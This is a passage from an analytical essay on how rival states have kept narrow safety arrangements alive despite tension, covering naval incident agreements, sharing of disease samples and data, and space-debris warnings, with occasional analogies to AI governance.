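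The hardest test followed that September, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. The Soviet navy then harassed the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. Washington protested as the agreement prescribed, and the harassment stopped. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth, who attended the 1984 review, told Winkler that the Soviets had done everything possible to preserve the agreement. Another delegate, Captain Edward Melanson, thought this was because dealing directly with the US Navy set the Soviet navy apart from the other Soviet services, which gave its admirals their own stake in preserving it.

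The carve-out also held when Western governments sanctioned Russia in 2014 after it annexed Crimea. The U.S. and Russian navies still met in Moscow in June 2016 (U.S. European Command, *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*) and again in May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021).

This is good evidence that a narrow safety agreement can survive steady coercion, as expected from the repeated game, but weaker evidence about a trade war between big trading partners. The United States and the Soviet Union bought little from each other, and Moscow could replace much of the embargoed grain from other sellers. Neither side had anything like China's hold over rare earths, so the sanctions gave their leaders less reason to look for other things to cut off.

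### The Chinese record

In January 1998 Washington and Beijing signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It commits the two defence ministries to meet every year to discuss safety at sea and in the air, but it contains no rules for captains. American policymakers had rejected calls to copy the 1972 agreement, and Pedrozo, a former Navy lawyer who worked on the talks with China, thinks they were right.

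The next year American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war with Yugoslavia and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington called the bombing a mistake, but Beijing did not believe it. The two presidents had had a direct telephone line for about a year, but when Bill Clinton tried to call Jiang Zemin to apologise, Jiang did not speak to him for a week. China also suspended military contacts.

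On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about seventy miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American crew landed on Hainan without permission, and China held them for eleven days. In the first hours the US ambassador could not get senior Chinese officials to take his calls. The consultative agreement played no part in ending the crisis, and the special meeting about the collision did not take place until September, in Guam.

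By Pedrozo's account, Chinese warships and military pilots behaved more carefully after that, but other vessels took over the harassment. In March 2009, two cargo ships directed by three Chinese government vessels tried to snag the sonar cable towed by the US surveillance ship *Impeccable*, then stopped in front of the ship, forcing an emergency halt. Two months later, fishing boats came within ninety feet of another American surveillance ship, the *Victorious*.

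Barack Obama and Xi Jinping tried to fill the gap in November 2014 with two memoranda. One provides for notice of major military activities. The other sets rules of behaviour for encounters between ships, which the two sides extended to air encounters in 2015. Neither memorandum is legally binding, and incidents continued. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* lists dangerous encounters with American patrol aircraft in 2015 and 2018, and a near-collision in 2018 between the destroyer *Decatur* and a Chinese warship. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of its aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. Like the Cold War figures, that count comes from only one side.

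Contacts between Washington and Beijing also kept breaking off. China called off the maritime talks, among others, in August 2022. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined the US defence secretary's request to talk. The ministers eventually resumed meeting, but China refused another meeting in November 2024, the first breakdown in a year (Robertson 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). Moscow and Washington, by contrast, first used their hotline in a crisis during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, before they had any agreement on incidents at sea.

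Late 2026 is one of the better periods for military talks between Washington and Beijing. Before Xi's September visit, the two sides were discussing ways to improve their military communication channels (The Star, *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties when Xi visits*, 2026). A working group on crisis communication met for the fourth time in Washington on 2 and 3 November (Xinhua, *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S*, 2026). From 18 to 20 November, officers met in Shanghai under the 1998 agreement, reviewed how the rules of behaviour had worked over the past year and set an agenda for 2027 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting*, 2026). A Chinese military expert told Global Times that regular talks of this kind could reduce miscalculation (*China, US hold military maritime safety talks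 in Shanghai*, 2026).

Chinese officials described both November meetings as ways of carrying out what the two presidents had agreed. If the meetings depend on good relations between the presidents, they may stop when those relations go bad, which is when the two militaries would need them most. The AI incident channel announced in September is also backed by the two presidents, so it may be vulnerable in the same way.

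### Would equal fleets have helped?

Pedrozo's first explanation is that the Soviet fleet matched the American one and the Chinese fleet did not. In 1971 the head of the US Navy told the Senate that "we would lose" to the Soviet navy, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, though people later argued over whether that navy had been weaker than it seemed. By Pedrozo's count, the United States had 11 aircraft carriers around 2010 and China had none. He feared that an agreement treating the two navies as equals would give the Chinese navy prestige it had not earned and perhaps a bigger budget.

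But if Melanson was right, that sort of prestige made the Soviet admirals protect the 1972 agreement. And if unequal fleets had been the main obstacle, encounters should have become safer as China caught up. China now has three carriers and more warships than the United States, and the 180 intercepts the Pentagon counted happened during that buildup.

The difference seems to depend more on where the fleets sail than on their size. Soviet ships patrolled off both American coasts, so a rule that protected crews on surveillance missions protected Soviet crews too. American ships and aircraft constantly watch China's coast, while Chinese ones seldom come near California, so a similar rule mostly helps Americans.

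### Did the Chinese agreements need better rules?

The 1998 agreement between Washington and Beijing lacked the rules of behaviour in the 1972 agreement between Washington and Moscow, and for years this was the natural explanation for why it worked less well. Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, rejected that explanation in 2011, saying that the ordinary international rules for avoiding collisions were enough. The 2014 memoranda provided a rough test. Since then Washington and Beijing have had rules of behaviour and a yearly meeting to review them, which on paper is close to what Washington and Moscow had, but the *Decatur* still nearly collided with a Chinese warship.

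The comparison isn't quite a fair test of the rules, because political quarrels interrupted the meetings between Washington and Beijing that were supposed to make them work. According to McKinney, Winkler considers the yearly reviews and the attaché channel essential to the survival of the 1972 US-Soviet agreement. Rules may do little without regular reviews, but that doesn't explain why Beijing was so much more willing than Moscow to skip one.

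Rules between two navies also would not have covered the cargo ships that stopped the *Impeccable*, and even the 1973 protocol would have protected such ships without restraining them. A government can keep its promise and still apply pressure by using someone the promise does not bind. The same could happen with AI if a state promised that its armed forces would not do something, then had a private company or a friendly hacking group do it.

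### Safer patrols, or fewer?

Beijing's desire to end American patrols, rather than make them safer, explains most of the record. A coastal state has special rights over fish, oil and other resources out to 200 nautical miles. China argues that foreign military surveillance in this zone threatens its security and that it has the right to forbid it. The United States, like most maritime powers, argues that the law gives coastal states control of resources there but leaves foreign navies free to sail and conduct surveillance. American officials say that their Chinese counterparts have compared safety rules to giving a speeding driver a seat belt.

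On this view, the danger of a collision is useful to Beijing because it may make Washington send fewer patrols. A rule that removed the fear of a collision would remove that deterrent. The game in the last section assumed that both states gain when both keep the safety promise. If one of them thinks the promise will bring more of the conduct it objects to, cooperating may leave it worse off than having no agreement, and patience would not then make it cooperate. Rules for the safe military use of AI could meet the same objection, since they would most benefit whichever side used AI more.

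Pedrozo is hostile to China, but his account of the consultative meetings is credible. He writes that Chinese delegates used the meetings to object to American surveillance and to arms sales to Taiwan. He also warns that Beijing would use any negotiation over new rules to demand minimum distances from its coast, as Moscow did in 1971.

The best support for this explanation comes from Soviet behaviour. In February 1988 two American warships, the *Yorktown* and the *Caron*, sailed through waters off Crimea that Moscow claimed as its territorial sea, to show that they needed no permission. Soviet frigates rammed them both. The two navies had followed the 1972 agreement for nearly 16 years, but it did not apply there, and the law was in dispute. When Americans came close to the Soviet coast to make a legal point, the Soviets behaved much as the Chinese have. One episode can't prove the explanation,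 but in this one only the place and the dispute changed, whereas in the comparison with China one of the navies is different too.

In *Beyond Competition?*, a talk at the Wilson Center, Yuan Zhang of Wuhan University drew a more sceptical conclusion from American records of the original negotiations. He argued that each government wanted to reduce incidents in whatever way suited its other aims, and that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing the tension. That seems right, but it is not much of a criticism, since fewer sailors died and Schelling and Halperin never held that arms control had to end the quarrel.

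Washington and Moscow dealt with the Black Sea dispute separately. At the next yearly review, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin agreed with his Soviet counterpart that the American voyages had been needlessly provocative, and he recommended backing off. In September 1989, at Jackson Hole in Wyoming, Moscow accepted that warships may pass through territorial waters without asking permission, and Washington stopped sending ships to assert that right, though it never quite said so. McKinney suggests a similar bargain for the South China Sea, in which Beijing would recognise the right and Washington would use it less provocatively. Pedrozo thinks that China might change its view of the law, as the Soviet Union did, once its own navy operates far from home. China now has the ships to do this, but it has so far continued to object to being watched.

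## When have rivals shared disease data, and when have they withheld it?

Beijing had a reason to leave encounters at sea dangerous, because it wanted American ships to stay away. Governments seldom have a similar reason to let an epidemic run, since a virus that one country fails to contain will usually spread to its rivals and back again. But containing an outbreak takes information that only the affected country has, such as who is ill and the virus's genetic sequence. Washington exchanged a good deal of this information with Moscow during the Cold War and with Beijing for more than a decade after 2003. Governments have also withheld it, mainly because it was worth money, might bring blame, or touched on weapons.

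### An American vaccine and Soviet children

In the mid-1950s the American virologist Albert Sabin had a promising polio vaccine made from live, weakened virus, but he could not test it properly in the United States. He needed millions of people who had never had a polio vaccine, and American doctors were already giving children Jonas Salk's vaccine, made from killed virus. Polio was rising in the Soviet Union, where Stalin's government had denied for years that it was a problem. Mikhail Chumakov and two other Soviet virologists toured American laboratories in January 1956, and Sabin went to the Soviet Union that June, according to Scientific American's *Revealed*.

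Sabin supplied virus strains, methods and enough vaccine for 300,000 children, and the Soviet side ran the trials. Vargha (2018) reports in *Sabin Saves the Day* that Anatoli Smorodintsev began with 67 children in 1957 and had reached 20,000 by 1958. Chumakov then ran a far larger trial. By the end of 1959 the two teams had vaccinated more than 15 million people in 14 Soviet republics. That December the health minister ordered that everyone between two months and 20 years old, 77 million people, be vaccinated by the following July.

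The Soviet side took the greater risk. A weakened virus can regain its strength, as a similar vaccine by another American researcher, Hilary Koprowski, had done in a 1956 trial in Belfast. Domokos Boda, a Hungarian paediatrician who went to Moscow to study the vaccine, met Soviet virologists who noted that the Americans had tested Salk's vaccine, but not Sabin's, on their own people. Some of them suspected a plot to destroy millions of Soviet children. Boda's delegation recommended the vaccine to Hungary anyway and kept quiet about the controversy. Soviet health officials also resisted the big trial. Chumakov's son told Scientific American that his father bypassed them by using a Kremlin telephone reserved for the most senior officials to ask Anastas Mikoyan, one of the country's rulers, for permission.

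The US Defense Department warned that the materials and research could help someone make biological weapons, but the FBI and the State Department let Sabin go ahead. Polio would have made a poor weapon because most people who catch it never fall ill, which may be why the warning did not stop him.

Many Western scientists distrusted the Soviet results. Sabin complained that the usual reaction was "you can't trust anything those people do". A World Health Organization representative then confirmed that the vaccine was safe and had reduced paralysis. The United States fully licensed the vaccine in 1962 and relied on it for three decades, so American children benefited from the Soviet results.

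### Soviet vaccine and American money

Moscow made the next offer in May 1958, when Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, asked the WHO to eradicate smallpox worldwide. The Soviet Union had ended its own epidemics by 1936 but still had hundreds of cases a year, imported from countries such as Iran and Afghanistan. Zhdanov promised 25 million doses a year of a freeze-dried vaccine that could survive hot climates.

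Washington was unenthusiastic about the idea. Manela explains in *A Pox on Your Narrative* that the United States was already paying for much of a WHO campaign against malaria, which the Soviets saw as a bid for influence in poor countries. For several years the smallpox programme had one medical officer in Geneva, four field staff and a budget of 100,000 to 200,000 dollars. By 1965 the malaria campaign was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation. President Lyndon Johnson wanted a cheap and uncontroversial way to show that he believed in international cooperation, and in May he said the United States was ready to help end smallpox by 1975.

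The full campaign to eradicate smallpox began in 1967, when the disease was still killing about two million people a year, and succeeded in 1977. The Soviet Union gave nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion vaccine doses. The programme cost 98 million dollars. The United States paid 25 million directly and was the largest donor to the WHO and other international organisations, which paid about a third. It also provided the programme's head, Donald Henderson of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

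The two governments mainly risked their prestige. Soviet officials protested at first that a Russian should run a campaign the Soviet Union had proposed, and they accepted Henderson only after checking his background. He took care to credit them publicly, and when some Soviet vaccine turned out to be substandard, he raised the problem privately. The two governments never had to agree on their reasons for cooperating, and American officials could tell voters that healthier countries would resist communism.

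Manela suggests several reasons why the arrangement lasted. Once the leaders had approved it, they paid it little attention, which left mid-level health officials free to do the work. Neither government could easily use it to pressure poor countries, as Johnson had tried to do with food aid to India. And the WHO could take the credit that neither superpower would have conceded to the other. Although Manela doesn't put it this way, donating doses also revealed almost nothing of military or commercial value, because the vaccine dated from 1796.

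Hotez (2017) argues in *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy* that joint vaccine projects have improved relations between the two countries as well as health. The evidence that they improved health is overwhelming, but there is little evidence that they improved relations, since the campaign ran through the Vietnam War and several proxy conflicts without visibly shortening any of them.

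### The outbreak that Moscow hid

In 1971, during the eradication campaign, smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a Soviet port on the Aral Sea. Ten people caught it and three died. Soviet doctors contained the outbreak, but Moscow did not report it to the WHO, although the campaign depended on finding every case.

The outside world learned the details in 2002, when Jonathan Tucker and Raymond Zilinskas, two American specialists in biological weapons, published the official Soviet report. The first patient had been on a research ship that sailed near Vozrozhdeniya Island, where the Soviet military tested biological weapons. Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet deputy health minister, said a weapons test caused the outbreak. Other specialists think the first patient may have caught the virus on shore, and the question remains unsettled.

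Whatever the cause, an honest report would have drawn investigators towards the island. So the government that gave away over a billion doses of vaccine also hid an outbreak of the same disease, and Washington did not find out in time for it to matter. A carve-out can therefore achieve its purpose while one party secretly works on a weapon in the same field, and good conduct inside the carve-out is poor evidence of good conduct elsewhere.

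### Indonesia puts a price on its samples

For half a century, governments had sent influenza virus samples without payment to a network of WHO laboratories, which tracked new strains and supplied material for vaccines. Late in 2006 Indonesia, which had suffered badly from H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending samples of that strain. Indonesia and the WHO were not rivals as Washington and Moscow were, but the dispute is the clearest case of a state treating disease data as something to trade.

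An Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain that Indonesia had given to the WHO. The WHO also acknowledged that others had applied for patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the supplying countries' consent. According to *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, Indonesia objected that poor countries supplied the viruses for free and then could not afford the products companies made from them.

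Indonesia also argued that viruses fell under the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which recognises a state's rights over the genetic resources on its territory. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* identifies the dispute as the first in which a state explicitly invoked the convention over access to a human disease.

Indonesia refused to share H5N1 viruses for most of 2007. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* records that it partly resumed sharing that September, although the underlying dispute was unresolved. Member states had asked the WHO in May to work out fairer rules. Negotiators met in Geneva in November but did not agree until April 2011. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework the next month.

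The framework works through two standard contracts:

- **Between laboratories.** Countries send flu viruses with pandemic potential to the WHO network, and the laboratories that handle them agree not to seek patents on them.
- **Between the WHO and companies.** A vaccine maker that receives the viruses has to choose at least two commitments from a list. It can, for instance, donate at least 10 per cent of its vaccine output during a pandemic, or reserve at least 10 per cent for the WHO at affordable prices.

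Companies that use the network also pay about half of its running costs every year.

Indonesia had used its samples to bargain, and it got a rule that other countries wanted too. But the dispute led to more than four years of uncertainty about a virus that had killed most of the Indonesians known to have caught it. The framework also hasn't been tested in a flu pandemic, because the last one was in 2009, before the companies had signed anything.

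A virus also loses its bargaining value once it spreads abroad. In 2016, Brazil's laws on genetic resources held up foreign access to Zika virus samples. Then Zika reached Puerto Rico, where American scientists could collect samples themselves, which left little to negotiate.

### From SARS to H7N9

China at first hid SARS, the pneumonia that broke out in its south in November 2002. By the time the outbreak ended in the summer of 2003, the disease had spread to more than two dozen countries and killed nearly 800 people. The embarrassment made the Chinese government more open. It dismissed its health minister and Beijing's mayor, built a national reporting system and began working closely with the American CDC. In 2005 China and the United States set up a joint programme on emerging diseases, and American specialists in Beijing helped train Chinese outbreak investigators. That year WHO members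 also revised the International Health Regulations, which now require governments to report a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing the event.

The cooperation helped in 2013. On 31 March China told the WHO that three people had caught H7N9, a bird flu never before seen in humans, and posted the virus's genetic sequences in an international database the same day. The US CDC had a live sample by 11 April and could start work on a vaccine.

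That openness didn't last. In August 2018 the New York Times reported that China had refused for more than a year to send newer H7N9 samples to American laboratories. Scientists worried that the trade war would reduce sharing further, and it may have, but the refusals began before the first tariffs of 2018.

The United States also reduced its own access. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the CDC's staff in China had fallen from about 47 to 14 since Trump took office in 2017. One of the lost posts belonged to an American epidemiologist who worked inside China's disease-control agency until July 2019. Had she stayed, she might have heard about the Wuhan cases before Washington did, though she could not have made Chinese officials publish anything.

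### January 2020

Doctors in Wuhan noticed a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases in late December 2019. Several Chinese laboratories sequenced the new coronavirus within days, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology had its full genome by 2 January. On 3 January China's National Health Commission ordered laboratories not to publish anything about the virus without permission.

Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, finished sequencing the new coronavirus on 5 January 2020. On 11 January, with Zhang's agreement, the Australian virologist Edward Holmes put the sequence on a public website. Chinese officials released sequences from government laboratories soon afterwards. On 12 January the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification". The Associated Press later found that the government had held back the genome for more than a week after three state laboratories had decoded it. The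 delay mattered because the vaccine maker Moderna settled on its design two days after Zhang's sequence appeared.

Part of the delay occurred in the United States. A researcher in Beijing had submitted a nearly complete sequence to GenBank, an American public database, on 28 December. GenBank's staff asked for missing technical details, got no answer and never published it. Members of Congress revealed this only in 2024.

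Washington offered in early January 2020 to send CDC experts, but Beijing let no foreign team work on the outbreak until a WHO mission arrived in February. Scientists in the two countries were still on good terms, and the heads of their disease-control agencies spoke by telephone on 3 January. The obstacle was higher in government. Chinese officials had reason to fear their superiors as much as foreign criticism, and local officials had already reprimanded doctors for warning colleagues. The smallpox campaign had benefited from leaders' inattention, but this time leaders were paying attention, and Zhang could publish only by going around them.

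### What an honest answer could cost

The dispute over the virus's origin has been harder to manage than the delay. An international team spent four weeks in China in early 2021, and the WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said afterwards that the team had struggled to get raw data. Beijing rejected the WHO's proposal for a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan. In June 2025 the WHO's advisory group on origins reported that China still had not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information on the work and safety practices of the city's laboratories. The group had also asked other governments for the intelligence reports behind their views on the origin, but had received none.

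By then, blame for the pandemic had financial consequences. Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, and the next month China imposed duties of about 80 per cent on Australian barley, officially because of dumping and subsidies. In March 2025 a US federal judge ordered China to pay Missouri more than 24 billion dollars for hoarding protective equipment early in the pandemic. The ruling did not concern the origin of the virus, but any Chinese official deciding whether to release old laboratory records would have noticed it.

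American agencies also have something to lose, because the US government helped pay for research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan. It has since cut off funding to the institute there, and in May 2025 Trump barred federal money for the riskiest virus research in China. Past cooperation became a liability for the people who took part in it.

Washington and Moscow had a small group of officers discuss blame for naval incidents privately. Nobody has built a similar arrangement for outbreaks, and doing so would be much harder. A collision that hurts nobody can be kept among the few people who saw it, but COVID-19 killed millions of people, and their families want to know why.

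### Which refusals can a deal end?

| Reason for withholding | Clearest case | What brought the information out |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | Indonesia's H5N1 samples, 2006–07 | Talks on a share of the vaccines, which led to the 2011 framework |
| Blame | Chinese data on COVID-19, from 2020 | Individual scientists published some of it; much is still missing |
| Military use | Smallpox in Aralsk, 1971 | Publication of the Soviet report in 2002, after the Soviet Union had collapsed |

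A government that withholds data for their commercial value will share them for the right price, so ordinary bargaining can work. A government that is hiding a weapons programme treats the information as it would a denial measure and won't trade it for any offer of vaccines. A government that fears blame is somewhere in between. It may want only a promise that nobody will punish it for what the data reveal, but a rival government can't fully make that promise because it doesn't control its own country's courts, press or next election.

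Governments can also have mixed motives for withholding data. During the H5N1 dispute, Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, complained about vaccine prices and alleged that Americans could turn the samples into weapons. She pointed out that some H5N1 sequences were held in a restricted database at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, called the charge the nuttiest thing he had ever heard. The weapons allegation was probably wrong, but the database did exist. Indonesia later closed a US Navy medical laboratory in Jakarta. Such suspicion may grow as AI models get better at helping people design pathogens, because published sequences then become more useful to attackers.

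Economic coercion affects the three kinds of refusal differently. It can make data more valuable in bargaining, and it makes blame more damaging because the accuser can impose penalties. It has little effect on military secrets, which governments would keep anyway.

### A pandemic agreement without Washington

On 20 January 2025 Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO. He cited the agency's handling of COVID-19 and its lack of independence from member states, and complained that China paid far less. The order also pulled American negotiators out of the pandemic treaty talks. The withdrawal from the WHO took effect a year later. Washington has since used issue linkage with individual African governments, negotiating health-aid deals and asking for outbreak data and samples in return.

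The other members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding. It extends the 2011 bargain from influenza to other dangerous pathogens. Participating companies would give WHO quick access to about 20 per cent of the vaccines, drugs and tests they make in a pandemic, at least half of it donated. But governments left the rules on sharing pathogens and benefits to an annex, and the agreement cannot take effect without it.

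Negotiators missed their first deadline for the pathogen-sharing annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement, and in May 2026 the World Health Assembly gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two plans under discussion in July. Under the African countries' plan, each country or region would keep its own samples and raw data, and users would sign binding contracts before getting access. The European Union's plan would link existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with lighter conditions for some users. Both plans include a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO and a code for tracing each sample and the data derived from it. The EU fears that heavy contracts would slow research and push scientists and companies to get their data elsewhere.

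The September talks produced no consensus, but delegates on both sides reported a calm atmosphere and some convergence (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). When they met again on 2 November, Pakistan's delegate answered the objection that companies can get sequences anyway: "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Indonesia made the same argument in 2006, and it fairly describes why commercial refusals end. The governments advanced the text in that round but did not finish it, and they now aim to submit it to the assembly in May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

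China is in these talks as a member of the Group for Equity, whose 33 states, including India, Indonesia and Brazil, want stronger guarantees of benefits. The main bargain is between countries that expect to supply pathogens and countries with large drug companies, so it would do little about the quarrel between Washington and Beijing even if both took part. It also doesn't address the blame that keeps the Wuhan data closed.

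American companies might still join. WHO's *Draft PABS Annex text* (2026) lists the participants as laboratories, databases, commercial users that have signed contracts with the WHO, and non-commercial users that accept its terms. Under that wording, an American vaccine maker could join while its government stayed outside, unless Washington told it not to.

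## How do rivals exchange warnings about space debris?

No government could keep a shattered satellite secret for three decades, as the Soviet government did with the Aralsk smallpox outbreak, because other countries' radars soon find the pieces. The pieces also threaten every operator whose satellites cross their path, including the operator that created them.

Low Earth orbit, the busiest region of space, holds more than 16,000 active satellites travelling at about 28,000 kilometres an hour. At that speed a fragment wider than one centimetre would probably disable a spacecraft and one wider than ten would destroy it, according to European Space Agency estimates cited in *How China's space weapons could threaten America* (Cook, 2026). There are 40,000 tracked fragments wider than ten centimetres, according to *Space situational awareness in Southeast Asia* (Tsyrulneva, 2026). Far more are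 too small to track reliably. In November 2025 debris apparently cracked a window of Shenzhou-20, a crew capsule docked at China's Tiangong space station, and the crew had to come home in a different capsule.

Collisions in orbit create debris, which can cause more collisions. N objects drifting uncontrolled through the same region form about N²/2 pairs that could collide, so doubling the number of objects roughly quadruples the number of collisions. NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais described this chain reaction in *Collision Frequency of Artificial Satellites* (1978). In February 2009, an American communications satellite, Iridium 33, and a dead Russian one, Cosmos 2251, became the first two intact spacecraft to collide by accident.

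Since 2000, four states have also created debris by deliberately destroying one of their own satellites with a missile launched from the ground or a ship.

| Test | Approximate height | Fragments catalogued | What became of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | 860 km | More than 3,400 | Most were still in orbit nine years later |
| United States, February 2008 | 250 km | About 175 | All fell within two years |
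| India, March 2019 | 280 km | About 130 | All fell within about three years |
| Russia, November 2021 | 480 km | 1,805 | Most fell within two years |

How long debris stays in orbit depends mostly on its altitude. A few hundred kilometres up, thin air still drags fragments down, but China hit its old weather satellite, Fengyun-1C, higher up, where there is almost no air. NASA still counts that wreckage and the 2009 satellite collision among the significant sources of debris in orbit.

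Russia's anti-satellite test endangered the seven crew members of the International Space Station, two of them Russian, who had to shelter in their docked capsules. Some fragments reached an altitude of 1,440 kilometres. NASA first calculated that about 26 per cent of the pieces over a centimetre wide would remain in orbit after two years. When it repeated the calculation with the sun's actual activity, which was unusually strong and increased the drag, the figure fell to about 9 per cent (NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2024)). Russia could not have counted on such strong solar activity when it carried out the test.

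### A committee of engineers

Space agencies began cooperating on debris after the upper stage of a European Ariane rocket exploded in orbit in November 1986 and left 492 large pieces. NASA held a conference on such explosions in May 1987 and began regular meetings with ESA that October. By the end of 1989 it had set up similar working groups with Japan and the Soviet Union. Johnson's *Origin of the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee* explains that NASA's specialists merged the three sets of nearly identical meetings because they required too much time and travel. The American, European, Japanese and Russian delegations signed the committee's founding terms in Moscow in October 1993, and China's space agency joined in 1995.

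The committee now has 13 member agencies. Its working groups measure debris, model how the debris population will change, study shielding and look for ways to create less debris. The members also share data when a large object is about to fall to Earth out of control. Sharing this data reveals little, because not much about a dead rocket stage is secret. The committee has continued through the war between Russia and Ukraine. ESA's *IADC celebrates 30th anniversary at ESOC* lists both countries' space agencies as members in 2023, although membership alone doesn't show how much the two still worked together.

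In 2002 the committee's mitigation group started writing guidelines, which a United Nations committee used as the basis of its own in 2007. Operators should:

- release as little debris as possible in normal operation;
- empty leftover fuel and batteries at the end of a mission, so that they cannot explode later;
- estimate and limit the chance of an accidental collision;
- remove dead satellites from the busiest orbits, which for low orbit means within 25 years;
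- avoid deliberately destroying a satellite if that would leave long-lived debris.

The debris guidelines are voluntary. China's space agency had belonged to the committee for almost 12 years when the Chinese military destroyed the satellite Fengyun-1C, a few months before the UN adopted its own version of the guidelines. Governments have had more success getting their own companies to comply, since they can write the guidelines into licences.

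In a NASA simulation that J.-C. Liou ran in 2012, the debris population in low orbit grew by more than half over 200 years, with an average of 26 catastrophic collisions, even though 95 per cent of operators followed the 25-year rule. Liou assumed launches at the rate of 2004 to 2011, far below today's, which makes the forecast too low, but he also assumed that no satellite would ever maneuver to avoid a collision, which makes it too high. Chinese rockets launching large new fleets of satellites have left a growing number of stages too high to fall within 25 years, and some of the stages have broken apart, according to The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety*.

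### From a radar echo to a manoeuvre

The guidelines limit new debris, but satellites also need to avoid existing debris. The US military runs the main warning service, which works in four steps.

1. **Tracking.** The 18th Space Defense Squadron, part of the US Space Force, uses radars and telescopes around the world to follow objects down to about ten centimetres, and keeps a catalogue of their orbits.
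2. **Prediction.** Computers project the orbits several days ahead and pick out pairs that will pass close to each other. They estimate the miss distance, and also how wrong that estimate could be.
3. **Message.** The squadron sends the satellite's operator the time of the closest approach, the expected miss distance and the uncertainty. Chinese operators get these messages too.
4. **Decision.** The operator decides whether to move. No treaty lays down who gives way. If the other object is debris, only the satellite can move. If both can steer, the operators have to talk, because two evasive moves could bring the satellites together.

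The miss distance alone tells an operator little. Let r be the combined radius of the two objects, m the predicted miss distance, and σ the typical error in that prediction, the same in every direction. If r is small compared with σ, the chance of a collision is roughly

P ≈ (r² / 2σ²) × e^(−m² / 2σ²)

Suppose r is 10 metres and the predicted miss is 500 metres. If the typical error is also 500 metres, P is about 1 in 8,000. NASA moves the space station when the risk exceeds 1 in 10,000, unless moving would put the crew in more danger, so this satellite would probably have to move. If better data cut the error to 100 metres and the predicted miss stayed the same, P would fall to about 1 in 54 million and the satellite could stay put.

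The 2009 collision showed the risk of relying too heavily on a predicted miss distance. A public forecast had put the two satellites 584 metres apart at their closest. At the time, the US military did not check every active satellite for close approaches. It later extended its checks and offered warnings to operators worldwide.

An operator knows its satellite's path more accurately than radar can measure it, and also knows when it plans to move the satellite. SpaceX therefore argues that the main collision hazard is orbit data that other operators don't share (SatNews' *SpaceX Identifies Unshared Ephemeris Data as Primary Orbital Collision Hazard* (2026)). Its Starlink satellites made more than 355,000 avoidance manoeuvres in a year, as Pultarova (2026) reports in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, compared with nearly 50,000 in the six months to May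 2024. SpaceX has proposed wider data-sharing, but the plan needs its rivals' cooperation (Sayers (2026), in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle*).

A collision warning reveals little to a rival, while details of planned manoeuvres can reveal a lot. A government that published the future path of a spy satellite would show its rivals when to hide things, and Washington leaves many of its own secret satellites out of the public catalogue. The squadron can also produce a warning without Beijing's help, whereas a government that lost a dangerous AI model would have to report the theft itself. And Washington would gain nothing by withholding a warning, since the wreck of a Chinese satellite would threaten American ones.

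### What American law forbids, and what it allows

These warnings continue although Congress has severely limited contact between the two space programmes. In 2010 Charles Bolden, then head of NASA, visited China to explore joint projects. Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman who campaigned on human rights, objected, and in 2011 he added a clause to NASA's funding law. The clause, known as the Wolf Amendment, forbids NASA to spend money on any bilateral activity with China or on hosting official Chinese visitors. It also covers the White House science office. Congress has kept it in successive funding laws and later extended it to the National Space Council.

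John Holdren, who ran the White House science office, met Chinese officials in 2011 despite Congress's ban on such meetings, because he thought that foreign policy belonged to the president. The meetings cost about $3,500. Congress cut his office's budget, which showed officials early on that it would enforce the ban.

The law still leaves several routes open:

- **Meetings with several countries.** NASA can sit beside China's agency in the debris committee and at the UN.
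- **Other agencies.** The amendment doesn't apply to the Space Force, which sends the collision warnings, or to the US weather agency, which has often dealt with Chinese counterparts.
- **Certified exceptions.** NASA can work with China directly if, after consulting the FBI, it certifies to Congress that no sensitive technology or data will leak and that it will not knowingly deal with officials directly involved in human rights violations. The conditions appear in Secure World Foundation's *10 Years of the Wolf Amendment*. NASA used this route in 2023 so that American scientists could apply to study Chinese moon samples.

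The line between bilateral and multilateral work can produce odd results. Caltech runs a NASA laboratory, and under its guidance, *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL*, researchers on an international team may use Chinese data from the team's shared archive but may not sign an agreement with a Chinese organisation to get data.

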